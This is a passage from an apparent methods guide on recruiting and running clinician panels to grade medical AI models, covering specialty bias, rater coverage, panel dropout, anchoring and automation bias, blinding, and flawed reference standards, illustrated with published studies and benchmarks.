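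A panel's summary rating can hide a split between specialties. Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, reanalyzed ratings from a nine-member RAND panel on aortic aneurysm surgery, comparing its three vascular surgeons with the other six doctors. The surgeons' appropriateness ratings averaged 5.1 across 782 indications, compared with 4.5 for the others. Their necessity ratings averaged 6.8 across 221 indications, compared with 5.8 for the others. The panel's published ratings had conflicted with the recommendations of vascular surgeons' societies, and Herrin and colleagues attributed the conflict to this split.

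None of these comparisons shows why doctors favour their own procedures. They may know the evidence better, see less of the alternatives, or be protecting their income. Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments*, examined 22 studies of differences within panels and 30 of differences between them, and specialty was the only panellist characteristic for which they found much generalisable evidence. They also found an opposite pattern among people whose own work will be measured against a set of criteria, who judge those criteria more harshly than others do.

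That pattern would explain the findings of a British trial of family doctors and health service managers. Campbell, Hann and colleagues (1999), in *The effect of panel membership and feedback on ratings*, asked both groups to rate 240 possible indicators of the quality of primary care. The managers rated them higher than the doctors, whose work the indicators would measure. After the first round, members of each profession were randomly assigned to see either their own profession's ratings or everyone's. Those who saw everyone's ratings were influenced by the other profession. A panel's make-up can therefore affect the result twice, first through the votes and then through the feedback, although only the second effect was tested by random assignment.

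### When two panels follow the same recruiting rules

Most of these studies compared one panel with one other, so some of the difference may come from the particular people rather than their specialties. Measuring how much requires recruiting several panels in the same way. In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) did this for hysterectomy and for coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart by bypass surgery or angioplasty. For each procedure, they drew three panels of nine from experts whom the specialty societies had nominated, choosing at random within each specialty. The three panels rated the same scenarios independently.

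In 94% to 96% of scenarios, any two panels agreed on whether a heart procedure was inappropriate. But panels rated the procedure inappropriate in few scenarios, so two panels would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.52. Agreement on whether a heart procedure was necessary was much higher, with a kappa of 0.83. Agreement on whether a hysterectomy was inappropriate ranged from 70% to 88%, with a kappa of 0.51.

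Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's ratings to real patients who had had the procedures. The share of cases classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, so one panel could class about twice as many operations as inappropriate as another. The share classed as necessary varied by 20%. They concluded that such criteria may be useful for comparing groups of patients but should not by themselves direct the care of one patient. Similarly, if one panel grades two AI models, much of the effect of its strictness cancels out in the comparison. But if a panel finds that 4% of one model's replies are harmful, nine other doctors recruited in the same way might have found 8%.

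The largest experiment on composition, *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007), analysed 346 English clinicians in 20 groups, enough groups to separate the effect of specialty from differences between individuals. Some groups contained only general practitioners (GPs) and others mixed GPs with mental health professionals. They rated four treatments, including antidepressants and cognitive behavioural therapy, for chronic back pain, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic fatigue syndrome. On a nine-point scale, the GPs rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points lower than the mental health professionals did, and antidepressants about 0.3 points higher. Age and sex made much smaller differences.

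Yet mixing professions in a group had no significant overall effect on its ratings. The professions favoured different treatments, so their preferences partly cancelled out, which helps explain why this result seems to contradict the other studies. Carpenter and colleagues also infer that GPs in mixed groups rated much as GPs did among themselves. If so, adding another specialty to a panel changes the result mainly by adding its votes, and facilitators can't count on two specialists to persuade seven generalists. The study covered conditions with unclear causes and a large psychological element, so its result may not apply to questions that someone can settle by citing a kidney test result.

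### How many people to seat

Adding more doctors to a panel doesn't make up for having too few specialties. Suppose each doctor's rating differs from the best rating because of a slant shared by the whole specialty, typically 1 point, and an individual error, typically 1.5 points. If *n* doctors are split equally among *s* specialties with independent slants, the typical error of their average rating is √(1²/*s* + 1.5²/*n*).

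For nine doctors from one specialty, this comes to 1.12 points. Ninety doctors from the same specialty would reduce it only to 1.01, because averaging removes individual errors but leaves the shared slant. With nine doctors from three specialties, it would be 0.76. The sizes of the errors are invented, and the calculation assumes that no specialty is more likely to be right than another. In a 1978 theoretical study, Hogarth similarly concluded that adding a member who lowers the group's agreement can improve its accuracy more than adding one who is individually more accurate.

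Reliability seems to fall quickly when a panel has fewer than about six members and to improve little beyond about twelve. RAND panels usually have nine. Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues (2016), in *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, describe the usual mix as five academics and four practising clinicians, with no specialty dominating. But these sizes apply to the judgement of the whole panel. A panel of nine with two cardiologists provides a sample of only two for what cardiologists think. Nine is also too few for some purposes. Richardson found in 1972 that it took between 16 and 28 judges to rate the quality of care in a single case with a reliability of 0.95.

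### Building a coverage table

A test of medical AI may span dozens of subjects, so a facilitator has to check that suitable doctors judged each one. The facilitator can do this with a coverage table, which matches each clinical topic with the people qualified to rate it.

1. List the topics that each item requires. The gabapentin question belongs under kidney disease, pain and the care of older people.
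2. Decide in advance who counts as qualified for each topic, for instance someone with specialist certification who has treated such patients in the past three years. For a sore throat, the qualified rater is a GP.
3. For every item, count the qualified doctors who actually rated it. Counting those on the panel isn't enough when each doctor rates only some of the items.
4. Mark the items with one qualified rater or none.

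An invented test has 60 items, each on one topic for simplicity. The panel has two GPs, two cardiologists, a kidney specialist and a geriatrician, and three of the six rate each item.

| Topic | Items | Qualified doctors on the panel | Items with two qualified raters | With one | With none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 20 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Kidney disease | 15 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| Care of older people | 15 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
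| Pregnancy | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The researchers could truthfully write that a multidisciplinary panel of six, including three kinds of specialist, graded all 60 items, even though only 12 items had two qualified raters and 23 had none. The three doctors may well have agreed about the pregnancy questions, because they had all learned the same few rules at medical school and none had updated their knowledge since.

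The 25 items with one qualified rater need a different remedy. If the kidney specialist gives a 3 and two GPs give 8s, nobody can tell whether other kidney specialists would also object or this one misread the question. A second kidney specialist needs to rate the nine kidney items. For the pregnancy questions, the facilitator should recruit obstetricians or report that the test does not cover pregnancy.

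### Coverage in recent AI evaluations

*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) matched raters to cases more carefully than most studies do. In this benchmark, a language model plays several specialists who discuss a difficult published case and write a joint opinion. Six physicians, each with "cross-disciplinary expertise in multiple adjacent medical specialties", rated the results for 110 cases. They rated only cases within their own fields, and every case was judged from the standpoint of three specialties.

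The weak point is the reliance on "adjacent" specialties, because a doctor who can follow the reasoning in a neighbouring specialty may still miss an error that a full-time member of it would catch. If each standpoint came from one physician, every specialty's view of a case also rests on a single person, like the kidney items in the table. The cases came from a series that favours unusual and difficult diagnoses, where these limits matter most. One rating criterion was whether the AI had assembled a team without "a material expertise gap", and readers could fairly apply it to the six physicians too. The physicians' ratings were then used to tune an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' output, which scored 3,040 reports on other cases. Any subject that the physicians judged badly could therefore affect those scores too.

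*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) covers 36 specialties with 2,500 cases in Chinese. At least two licensed physicians created and annotated each case, with 30 criteria for marking an AI's reply. Each of the 490 cases at the hardest level spans, by definition, at least four specialties. Two physicians with one specialty each would leave at least two of those specialties without a qualified judge. Because the minimum number of physicians does not rise with difficulty, coverage is likely to be thinnest in the hardest cases. An audit by senior clinicians would catch some of the resulting mistakes, but it covered only about 20% of the cases.

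For HealthBench, OpenAI recruited a far larger group of 262 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries and 26 specialties, an average of ten per specialty. But nearly all the graded cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed had exactly two graders, so the average is of little use for judging the expertise applied to a particular conversation. If neither grader of a question about dialysis is a kidney specialist, the kidney specialists elsewhere in the group make no difference to the grade. The coverage table for HealthBench therefore has to come from the individual grading records.

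The mismatch can be far larger. *LiveMedBench* (2026) reports models' scores in 38 specialties, but only two physicians checked the quality of its cases and marking criteria. Even if each were qualified in three specialties, 32 specialties would have had no qualified reviewer. The two physicians agreed almost perfectly on the cases (above 0.95 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). However, two doctors can agree that a case looks sound when neither knows the specialty well enough to find the fault.

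*LiveClin* (2026) reports how many physicians it had in each subspecialty, which is the information a coverage table needs. Its 78 physicians answered 100 cases themselves to provide a human score for comparison, rather than grading AI. Each case needed answers from six physicians in a matching specialty. Of the 16 subspecialties listed under internal medicine, surgery and paediatrics, only three had six or more physicians: general internal medicine, general surgery and general paediatrics. Kidney medicine, endocrinology, neurosurgery and children's cancer had one each. For a kidney case, "matching" can therefore only have meant the broader specialty. At least five of the six answers must have come from doctors in other fields, so a model that beats the human score on kidney cases has outperformed mostly generalists.

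### Networks, countries and money

Many facilitators recruit people they know, as Goetschi and colleagues did for their mostly Swiss panel on painkillers. For a rare disease there may be little alternative. In *Metastatic Uveal Melanoma Surveillance*, Alban, Bowen and colleagues (2025) wanted advice on how to monitor patients after treatment for an eye cancer that affects five or six people per million each year. They invited 49 experts through existing professional networks, including the research group that led the study. The experts came from more than 40 specialised centres in the United States and Canada. These specialists know the disease better than anyone, but they are used to having good scanners and colleagues who can read the results. They may consider a scan every three months reasonable when a rural clinic could not arrange it. NOHARM also relies on academic specialists, so it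 carries the same risk.

Open applications reach people outside the organisers' network. For *Evaluating the Quality of Colorectal Cancer Care*, a German team advertised through medical societies and the internet, received 77 applications and chose 14 panellists by criteria set in advance, drawing lots between equally qualified candidates. The panel included two patient representatives, but no radiation oncologist applied, so the team had to ask the specialty's society to nominate one as an adviser. Random invitations are fairer, but most go unanswered. When Carpenter and colleagues wrote to randomly chosen GPs for the groups that met in person, 5.8% took part, and GPs willing to spend a day discussing chronic fatigue may have stronger views on it than other GPs.

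Country can matter as much as specialty. In 1997 Bernstein and colleagues compared an American and a Dutch panel on coronary angioplasty. The Americans rated 1% of the scenarios inappropriate and the Dutch 37%. Hutchings and Raine found no consistent pattern across countries, so a facilitator can't correct for nationality by adding or subtracting a point, and an international panel may just average local habits. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), clinicians instead adapted part of HealthBench for Japan. Its 80 cases are not a random sample, and the researchers warn against using them to estimate results across all clinical domains.

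Whoever pays the panellists can introduce a conflict of interest. In *Appropriateness of Ketoanalogues of Amino Acids, Calcium Citrate, and Inulin Supplementation*, a study of supplements for chronic kidney disease, the researchers recruited panellists through professional contacts and referrals, and the company Laboratorios Columbia Comercial paid them for their time. Readers therefore have reason to ask what the company sells and who chose the panellists, though payment alone doesn't show that anyone slanted their ratings.

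AI companies are in a similar position when they pay doctors to build the tests on which their own models will compete. The choice of cases can also create a conflict that panellists' declarations would not reveal. Zheng and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, discarded cases that were too easy for three leading models, from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google, and so selected cases on which those three did badly. Any model not used in the filter, including Alibaba's own, has an advantage in the comparison, even if every physician graded honestly.

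### When panellists leave between rounds

A panel can lose its balance when members drop out between rounds. The invented panel of three cardiologists and six general physicians disagrees about the heart tablets. If one cardiologist is too busy for the second round, only two of the remaining eight doctors object, and under the same thresholds the panel now reports agreement that the advice is appropriate.

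The eye cancer panel shows how to estimate the largest effect that dropout could have had. Of the 49 experts, 38 answered the first round, 36 the second and 31 the third. In the first round, 25 people (66%) supported a statement that certain patients should have CT or MRI scans instead of liver ultrasound. By the third round, support had risen to 88%. If the net loss of seven people had consisted entirely of opponents, support would have reached 25 out of 31, or 81%, even if nobody had changed their mind, which would have been enough to meet the study's 70% consensus rule. There is no sign that this happened, and discussion may well have persuaded people, but it is impossible to determine from the percentages alone how much of the rise was due to dropout.

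The balance of specialties barely changed between the second and third rounds. Medical oncologists went from 21 to 19, eye cancer specialists from 10 to 8 and radiologists from 4 to 3, while the one surgical oncologist stayed. The same comparison can't be made with the first round, which had the most participants, because it was anonymous even to the researchers, who asked for names and specialties only afterwards. A facilitator can avoid this problem by giving each panellist a code and recording their specialty from the start. The simplest check is then to recalculate the first-round result using only those who finished, because if support among them was already 81%, the later rounds added little.

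### Remedies and what they can't fix

Quotas, which reserve panel seats for particular groups, needn't be based on specialty. The RAND panels in *The impact of patient preferences and costs* deliberately included both clinicians who used spinal manipulation and clinicians who did not, which directly addresses the bias Coulter found in 1995.

But a seat doesn't guarantee influence. On a panel of nine, two members from the same specialty, like the two cardiologists, can object to every item and the panel will still report agreement. A specialty needs three seats to prevent that. Larger panels don't help, because the number of objections needed rises with panel size. At any size, at most three specialties can each have enough seats to block agreement alone, so a facilitator with five relevant specialties has to group them or report their views separately.

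Separate results for each subgroup are the most informative remedy and cost nothing once the ratings are in. "General physicians 7, cardiologists 2.5" tells a reader far more about the heart tablets than "median 7, agreement". Their weakness is the small numbers. The 2.5 comes from two people, and a test with hundreds of items and several subgroups will throw up some striking differences by chance. (Facilitators can also send each group's results separately as feedback, which is a different decision.)

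Weighting makes some ratings count for more than others. To give the two specialties equal weight, each of the two cardiologists would have to count as three and a half general physicians. The average would then fall from 6.3 to 5.0, which means "uncertain", although nobody gave that rating. Pollsters can weight by age because they know from a census how many people of each age there are, but there is no comparable source for how much a cardiologist's opinion should count. Weights are easier to defend when they only restore the balance the panel had before people dropped out.

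As another check, the facilitator can recalculate every item's median with each specialty's ratings left out in turn. If an item changes category, its result depends on who was invited. For example, the median with five cardiologists and four general physicians is 3, but it rises to 7.5 without the cardiologists.

The check can also mislead. With seven general physicians and two cardiologists, leaving out the cardiologists keeps the median at 7 because the majority had already outvoted them, and this could be misreported as a robust result. The check identifies specialties that drive a result but not those that were outvoted, so it should appear alongside the subgroup ratings. It works best on first-round ratings, because after feedback the remaining panellists may have moved towards the omitted specialty. Leaving out a specialty also shrinks the panel, so the thresholds for nine members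 no longer fit and the medians are the better comparison.

None of these remedies can add a view that nobody on the panel holds. If no obstetrician rated the pregnancy questions, there are no obstetricians' ratings to report separately, give more weight or leave out.

### Narrow panels and broad ones

The best argument for a narrow panel is that only a few people know the answers to some questions. Most GPs will never treat an eye melanoma, so if seven of them voted with two eye cancer specialists, the uninformed ratings would outnumber the informed ones. The majority vote on the faint fracture in the previous section failed for the same reason. A panel of subspecialists is the right choice for such questions, even though it will look unrepresentative.

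But people who know a treatment well are usually in the habit of using it, as the chiropractors and surgeons showed. Hutchings and Raine prefer panels from several specialties because such panels can take account of a wider range of opinion. Specialists also see a selected group of patients. *Guidance for post-discharge care following acute kidney injury* describes a British panel on the care of patients who go home after sudden kidney damage. Six of its ten members were GPs, two were specialist nurses, one was a kidney specialist and one was a hospital physician accredited in both acute and kidney medicine. That balance is sensible if GPs will do most of the follow-up. Two of the six GPs came from a group concerned with overdiagnosis, and a panel of kidney specialists might well have lacked that perspective.

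Many people who put health questions to a chatbot are patients, and clinicians are not a good substitute for them. In 1987 Lomas and colleagues asked two groups of stroke patients and one group of clinicians to list the situations in which a stroke patient most needs to be able to communicate. The two patient groups shared 52% of situations with each other but only 37% with the clinicians. A panel of doctors can judge whether a chatbot's reply about stroke is medically correct, but they may be no better than those clinicians at judging whether it dealt with what the patient was worried about.

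Choosing between a narrow and a broad panel is easier if the facilitator separates an item's factual questions from the decision about what the patient should do. Whether the two heart tablets can harm a dehydrated patient's kidneys, and how often patients fail to restart them, are factual questions for kidney specialists and cardiologists, though data from a study that counted cases would be better. Whether a 78-year-old woman should accept one of these risks to avoid the other depends on what she values and on who will check that she restarts her tablets. The panel for that decision should include her GP's colleagues and some patients, and the case they read should include the specialists' answers.

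## Running the first round without anchoring the raters

Anything the facilitator sends out with the items can sway panellists' ratings before they see each other's. If nine panellists all read the same draft answer first, their ratings may be similar largely because of the draft. Adding panellists doesn't help, because a bias they all share, whether from an anchor or a common specialty, doesn't average out.

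### What a panellist may see first

In the gabapentin case, reading the AI's reply first can make 300 mg three times a day look acceptable to a panellist who would have proposed far less. The reply also sets the topics, so if it leaves out falls, the panellist may not think of them either. (NOHARM's physicians faced a version of this, because language models had drafted the options they rated.)

Raters who see a model's name form expectations about its answers. A doctor who has had good advice from one company's chatbot may read a vague sentence from it as tactful, but read the same sentence from an unknown model as evasive.

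Facilitators often send a draft reference answer to save time. If the draft says "100 to 300 mg at night", a busy panellist may tidy the wording and leave the dose unchanged. A proposed score has a similar effect, since a panellist asked to confirm a 7 needs a reason only if they change it.

An earlier clinician's diagnosis is harder to handle because it is partly evidence. The ward doctor who wrote "pneumonia" had listened to the patient's chest, while the panellist has only the notes. The facilitator can pass on what the doctor found, such as crackles at the base of the right lung and a temperature of 38.9 °C, but withhold the diagnosis.

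Other items can act as anchors too. A mediocre reply looks good after five dangerous ones. If every panellist reads the items in the same order, the same reply benefits each time, and the panel may agree on a rating that is partly due to the order.

### How far doctors follow a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary information. Dratsch and colleagues measured it with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and the radiologists believed a new AI product had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* gives the percentage of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

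| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

This is close to showing a panellist a proposed score, and even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the drop won't carry over directly to a panel, because it includes whatever help the correct suggestions gave and because the experiment was designed to win the radiologists' trust before misleading them.

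*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below baseline. It adds that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often, and that showing the AI's reasons doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice. This matters for chatbots because their replies usually include reasons.

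Warning doctors about the problem may not be enough. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. ChatGPT's suggestions were error-free for one group, but the researchers had planted serious errors in those for the other. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician. The newsletter AI-Rx reports a drop of 14 percentage points from 84.9% in what appears to be the same trial, though it wrongly describes the comparison as AI against no AI.

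Clinicians also defer to machines outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites an earlier study in which clinicians accepted a machine's mistaken reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

Specialists may be less easily swayed. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. The evidence on whether the order of suggestions matters is also mixed. In an experiment reported in *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, it made no difference whether physicians saw the correct or the incorrect suggestions first.

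None of these experiments tested a Delphi panel. Panellists may read more critically than a doctor who consults an AI for help with a case, because they know their job is to find fault. But a chatbot's fluent prose may persuade more than a bare category does, which *Augmentation or erosion* describes as plausible but untested. A facilitator can still hide a suggestion that the panellists don't need, even if the exact size of the effect is unknown.

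Speaking order can anchor a group even if nobody in it reasons badly. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, simulated groups whose members ranked three options and announced their rankings in turn. After each announcement, the other members moved some way towards that ranking. In groups of 26 or more, the first speaker's original ranking was closest, or tied for closest, to the group's final ranking in 35% to 37% of runs, compared with about 8% for members who neither spoke first nor had the most influence. In groups of three, the figure was 54% for the first speaker and 64% for the most influential member.

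The simulation assumes that people move towards one another regardless of the reasons given, so it can't show how often doctors do this. But it does support collecting all the first ratings before anyone sees any of them. The web procedures for retinal images and sleep recordings had experts grade alone first, then review disputed cases one after another.

### Writing the reference before reading the answer

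Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested three chatbots on 150 patients' questions about breathing problems. Before any chatbot answered, five clinicians reviewed each question independently, then met to agree on a reference standard. The standard listed what a good answer had to contain, the warning signs it had to mention, how soon the patient needed care and which errors could do harm. If several courses of action were reasonable, the clinicians recorded all of them. They dropped ten candidate questions because they couldn't agree on a stable standard, and locked the rest.

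A locked standard can't drift towards a chatbot's answer. For example, a rater who reads a fluent reply that omits a warning can't then make that warning optional. But locking the standard also prevents raters from correcting any mistakes in it.

Two respiratory physicians then scored the answers independently. Xiao and colleagues don't say whether these two had also helped to write the standards. If they had, they might have marked down sound answers that differed from their own, although the acceptable ranges limit that risk. When the two disagreed on an important point, a senior physician decided after seeing both scores, which could have anchored the decision. This probably affected only a minority of answers, because the physicians' first scores agreed well, with a weighted kappa of 0.84 for accuracy and 0.82 for safety.

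In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) had pairs of specialists review 300 cases from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Each specialist read the case alone, then the pair met and agreed on a diagnosis. They saw the ward's diagnosis only after that, and said whether they agreed with it. Last, they scored one randomly chosen AI model's diagnosis and reasoning from 1 to 5.

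This order kept the ward's and the model's diagnoses from influencing the specialists' own. It did less to protect the model's score, because a pair that had just rejected the ward's diagnosis might score the model more generously if its diagnosis also differed from the ward's. Bassett and colleagues don't report hiding the source of each diagnosis from the specialists, and it would have been easy to guess because the ward's always came second and the model's always third.

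They dropped the safeguard for the 20 cases on which the specialists and the models disagreed most. The two most senior panels diagnosed these cases again while able to see the models' and the first panels' diagnoses. Three LLM judges then scored the models and the first panels against the senior panels' diagnoses. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the first panels, and the models averaged 2.93 out of 5 against the panels' 2.57. Bassett and colleagues conclude that the models may have been closer to the best available diagnosis than the experts who had judged them.

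That may be true, since a case where most of the models contradict two specialists is a sensible place to look for a specialist's mistake. But the senior doctors saw the models' diagnosis before settling on their own, and anchoring on it would have produced the same result. They also saw the first panel's diagnosis, which could have influenced them in the opposite direction, and nobody measured either effect. The same 20 cases would have made a much better test if the senior doctors had written down their own diagnosis before seeing the other two.

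### Hiding the source, and what still shows

In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) went further in hiding where an answer came from. Their AI, SensorFM, predicts conditions such as diabetes or depression from smartwatch data. For each of 31 real people, a language model wrote three health summaries. One drew on SensorFM's predictions, one on the person's actual results where these were available, and one on neither. Four physicians rated every summary on five scales. The researchers did not tell them that predictive AI models had produced some of the statements, in order to prevent anchoring.

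The physicians could still notice differences in content. For example, a summary that discusses a person's mood draws on information that a summary of steps and heart rate does not. From the labels "Model A", "Model B" and "Model C", the physicians could also tell that they were comparing models. The three summaries appeared side by side, so each could anchor the ratings of the other two.

Hiding the source of a statement can also deprive raters of information they need to judge it. The four physicians could check a remark about cholesterol against blood results, but they had no depression scores for checking a remark about mood. They showed no agreement on whether the summaries' claims were justifiable, with an intraclass correlation of −0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement. For relevance it was 0.65. Narayanswamy and colleagues attribute the low figure to physicians' differing standards for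 what counts as justified. The physicians may also have disagreed because they didn't know what the claims were based on. A facilitator can tell raters that a statement is a prediction from smartwatch data without naming the product that made it.

Writing style is the hardest thing to hide from raters. Xiao and colleagues removed the chatbots' names, timestamps and distinctive formatting and shuffled the answers, but kept the wording. The median answer was 182 words for ChatGPT-5.5, 156 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 139 for Grok 4.1. A physician who uses one of them daily may recognise its usual opening or the way it arranges advice. The model with the longest answers also had the most clinically acceptable ones, at 88%, against 81% and 74% for the other two. That ranking may be fair, because longer answers have more room for the required warnings, but blinding can't rule out that the physicians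 recognised ChatGPT or preferred fuller answers.

The facilitator can test the blinding by asking panellists, after their last rating, to guess which model wrote each answer. If three models each wrote a third of the answers, about a third of the guesses should be right by chance. A higher rate suggests that something revealed the models' identities, but it doesn't show that this changed any ratings. Panellists may also beat chance when the blinding worked, by crediting the best answers to the most famous model.

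Rewriting every answer in one house style would hide more, but the rewriter may drop a warning or make a dose less precise. The panel would then be grading the rewrite instead of the original answer.

### When agreement with the AI counts as the truth

An AI's output can shape the reference standard even if no panellist reads it. This happened in the retinal studies that skipped adjudication whenever the AI and a human grader agreed, and it can happen with lung scans too. Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, tested an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, on CT scans of 3,316 patients. The AI and the radiologist's report agreed on 3,221 patients, and the researchers accepted those answers without further review. Two readers reviewed the remaining 95 and could see both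 the report and the AI's output.

An invented example shows how this can affect the AI's score. Of 1,000 scans, 200 show a clot. The AI and the radiologist each find 170 of the clots and report no false ones. Each misses 30, and 20 of those are the same clots, because the same small clots are hard for both. Experts review only the scans on which the two differ, and always get them right.

| Who finds the clot | Clots | Reference standard | How the AI's answer counts |
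|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 160 | Clot | Correct |
| Only the AI | 10 | Clot, after review | Correct |
| Only the radiologist | 10 | Clot, after review | Wrong |
| Neither | 20 | No clot | Correct, though it is wrong |

The reference standard now contains 180 clots instead of 200. The AI found 170 of them, so its measured sensitivity, the share of clots it detects, is 170/180, or 94%. Its true sensitivity is 170/200, or 85%. Its accuracy over all 1,000 scans appears to be 99% but is really 97%. In general, if there are *N* clots, the AI finds *A* of them and both readers miss *M*, the rule raises measured sensitivity from *A*/*N* to *A*/(*N* − *M*).

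If the AI's misses were independent of the radiologist's, both would miss only four or five of the same clots, and the AI's measured sensitivity would be 87%. If the AI missed exactly the same 30 clots as the radiologist, its measured sensitivity would be 100%. The rule therefore gives a higher score to an AI that misses what the radiologist misses, and an AI trained on radiologists' reports could easily learn to do so.

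Langius-Wiffen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the scans on which the AI and the report agreed, but argue that shared errors would not have affected the comparison between the two. Such errors would slightly change the gap in sensitivity and would lower both scores more noticeably. If 26 of the 2,588 scans that both classified as clear, or 1%, did contain a clot, the AI's sensitivity would fall from 96.8% to 93.4% and the report's from 91.6% to 88.4%, while the gap would shrink only from 5.2 points to 5.0. Some shared misses are likely, because clots in the smallest branches made up 46 of the 60 that the report missed and 16 of the 23 that the AI missed.

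Researchers can estimate the rate of shared errors by reviewing a random sample of the agreed scans, mixed in with the disputed ones so that the reviewers can't tell which are which. If careful reviewers found no clots in 300 scans that had been agreed to be clear, the true rate of missed clots among such scans would probably be below 1%.

Specialists and models can also make the same errors because they rely on the same source. In the Johannesburg study, both read the radiologists' reports on the scans, and readable reports raised the models' scores by about 6% on average. If a report was wrong, both could repeat its mistake, and the models would get credit for it.

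*External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection* (Tudi, Abudoubari and colleagues, 2026) excluded equivocal scans, where senior radiologists couldn't confidently say whether there was a clot. Nobody can mark the AI right or wrong on these scans, so leaving them out of the accuracy figure is defensible. But an AI used in a hospital will still have to read them. If a tenth of the hospital's scans are equivocal, "95% accurate" applies only to the other nine-tenths. Researchers who exclude equivocal scans should report how many there were and how the AI classified them, because the AI is at fault if it gives a confident answer when the scan doesn't support one.

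### A procedure for the first round

1. Write the reference first. Each panellist reads the case without the AI's reply and writes down the acceptable answers, the points that any answer must include and the errors that would be dangerous. The facilitator settles the standard and locks it before anyone sees a reply.
2. Hide the source. The facilitator removes model names and telltale formatting, and shows no proposed scores. Earlier clinicians' findings stay in, and their conclusions come out.
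3. Randomise the order separately for each panellist, and keep replies to the same question apart.
4. Define every point on the scale with a clinical example.
5. Offer "cannot judge" as an answer.
6. Record a reason and a confidence level with each rating, before any feedback.

The first step needs a rule for correcting the reference, because an AI's reply will sometimes reveal a real error in it. The facilitator should then keep the old version, record the evidence for the change and rescore every model against the new one. Otherwise, only the model whose reply revealed the error would benefit from the correction. Writing references takes specialists' time, and Bassett and colleagues put the cost of their panels at about $40 a case, but the same reference can be used to grade every model that answers the question.

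The examples on the scale should come from cases outside the test, because an example taken from the test would suggest a score for that case. Xiao and colleagues trained their two physicians on 70 answers to separate pilot questions. The table below pairs shortened definitions from their safety scale with invented replies to someone who has twisted an ankle and can't put weight on it.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
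|---|---|---|
| 3 | Safe, with adequate warnings | Get an X-ray today, and go to hospital at once if the foot turns cold or numb |
| 2 | Unlikely to cause harm, but the warnings are incomplete | Get an X-ray today |
| 1 | Could delay care or falsely reassure | Rest for two weeks, then see a doctor if it still hurts |
| 0 | Clear potential for serious harm | Keep walking on it, even if the foot goes numb |

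Raters should have a "cannot judge" option separate from the middle of the scale. A 5 on the RAND/UCLA scale can mean either "uncertain" or "cannot judge", and both count the same in the median. A GP who can't assess a question about epilepsy drugs in pregnancy should be able to say so without pulling the median towards "uncertain". If many panellists choose "cannot judge", the item needs different raters or more information.

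Panellists need only a few words to give their reason and confidence level. For the gabapentin reply, one might write "poor kidney function, 90% sure" beside a 2, and another "usual starting dose, 60% sure" beside a 7. If the facilitator asks for reasons only after the feedback, the second panellist may also write "poor kidney function", and nobody will know who noticed it without the feedback.

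## How group feedback moves panellists

Suppose nine panellists have independently rated the AI's reply about gabapentin, and the facilitator sends each of them the result. A kidney specialist on the panel reads: "Your rating: 2. Group median: 7. Seven of the nine panellists gave 7 or more." Anonymity removes the pressure from any one senior colleague, and nobody on the panel will know if the specialist changes the 2 to a 6, but the specialist still knows that at least seven colleagues disagree.

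Asch's subjects, too, gave way to a majority that had no authority over them. Delphi panellists answer without the group watching, but they still see how many others disagree with them.

Some facilitators unintentionally add to the pressure to conform by asking only the panellists with outlying ratings to explain them. A tired panellist can avoid the extra writing by moving their rating towards the group's.

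### Learning from the group and yielding to it

Moving from 2 to 6 is learning if the feedback includes a comment that the woman has already taken this dose for a year without trouble and the specialist finds this in the notes, but it is yielding to the group if the specialist has seen only the numbers.

Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, describe two pressures that remain in a Delphi panel. Normative pressure is roughly the wish to fit in, while informational pressure comes from treating other people's answers as evidence. Seven doctors who judged separately are often a better guide than one, so a panellist who defers to them may well give a better rating.

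The panel gains nothing when the specialist adopts the view of those seven panellists, because its result already includes their ratings. The facilitator then in effect counts their information twice and loses the only rating that reflected the kidney result. Changing a rating in this way can therefore keep the panel from using everything its members know, even when it is sensible for a panellist who wants to be right.

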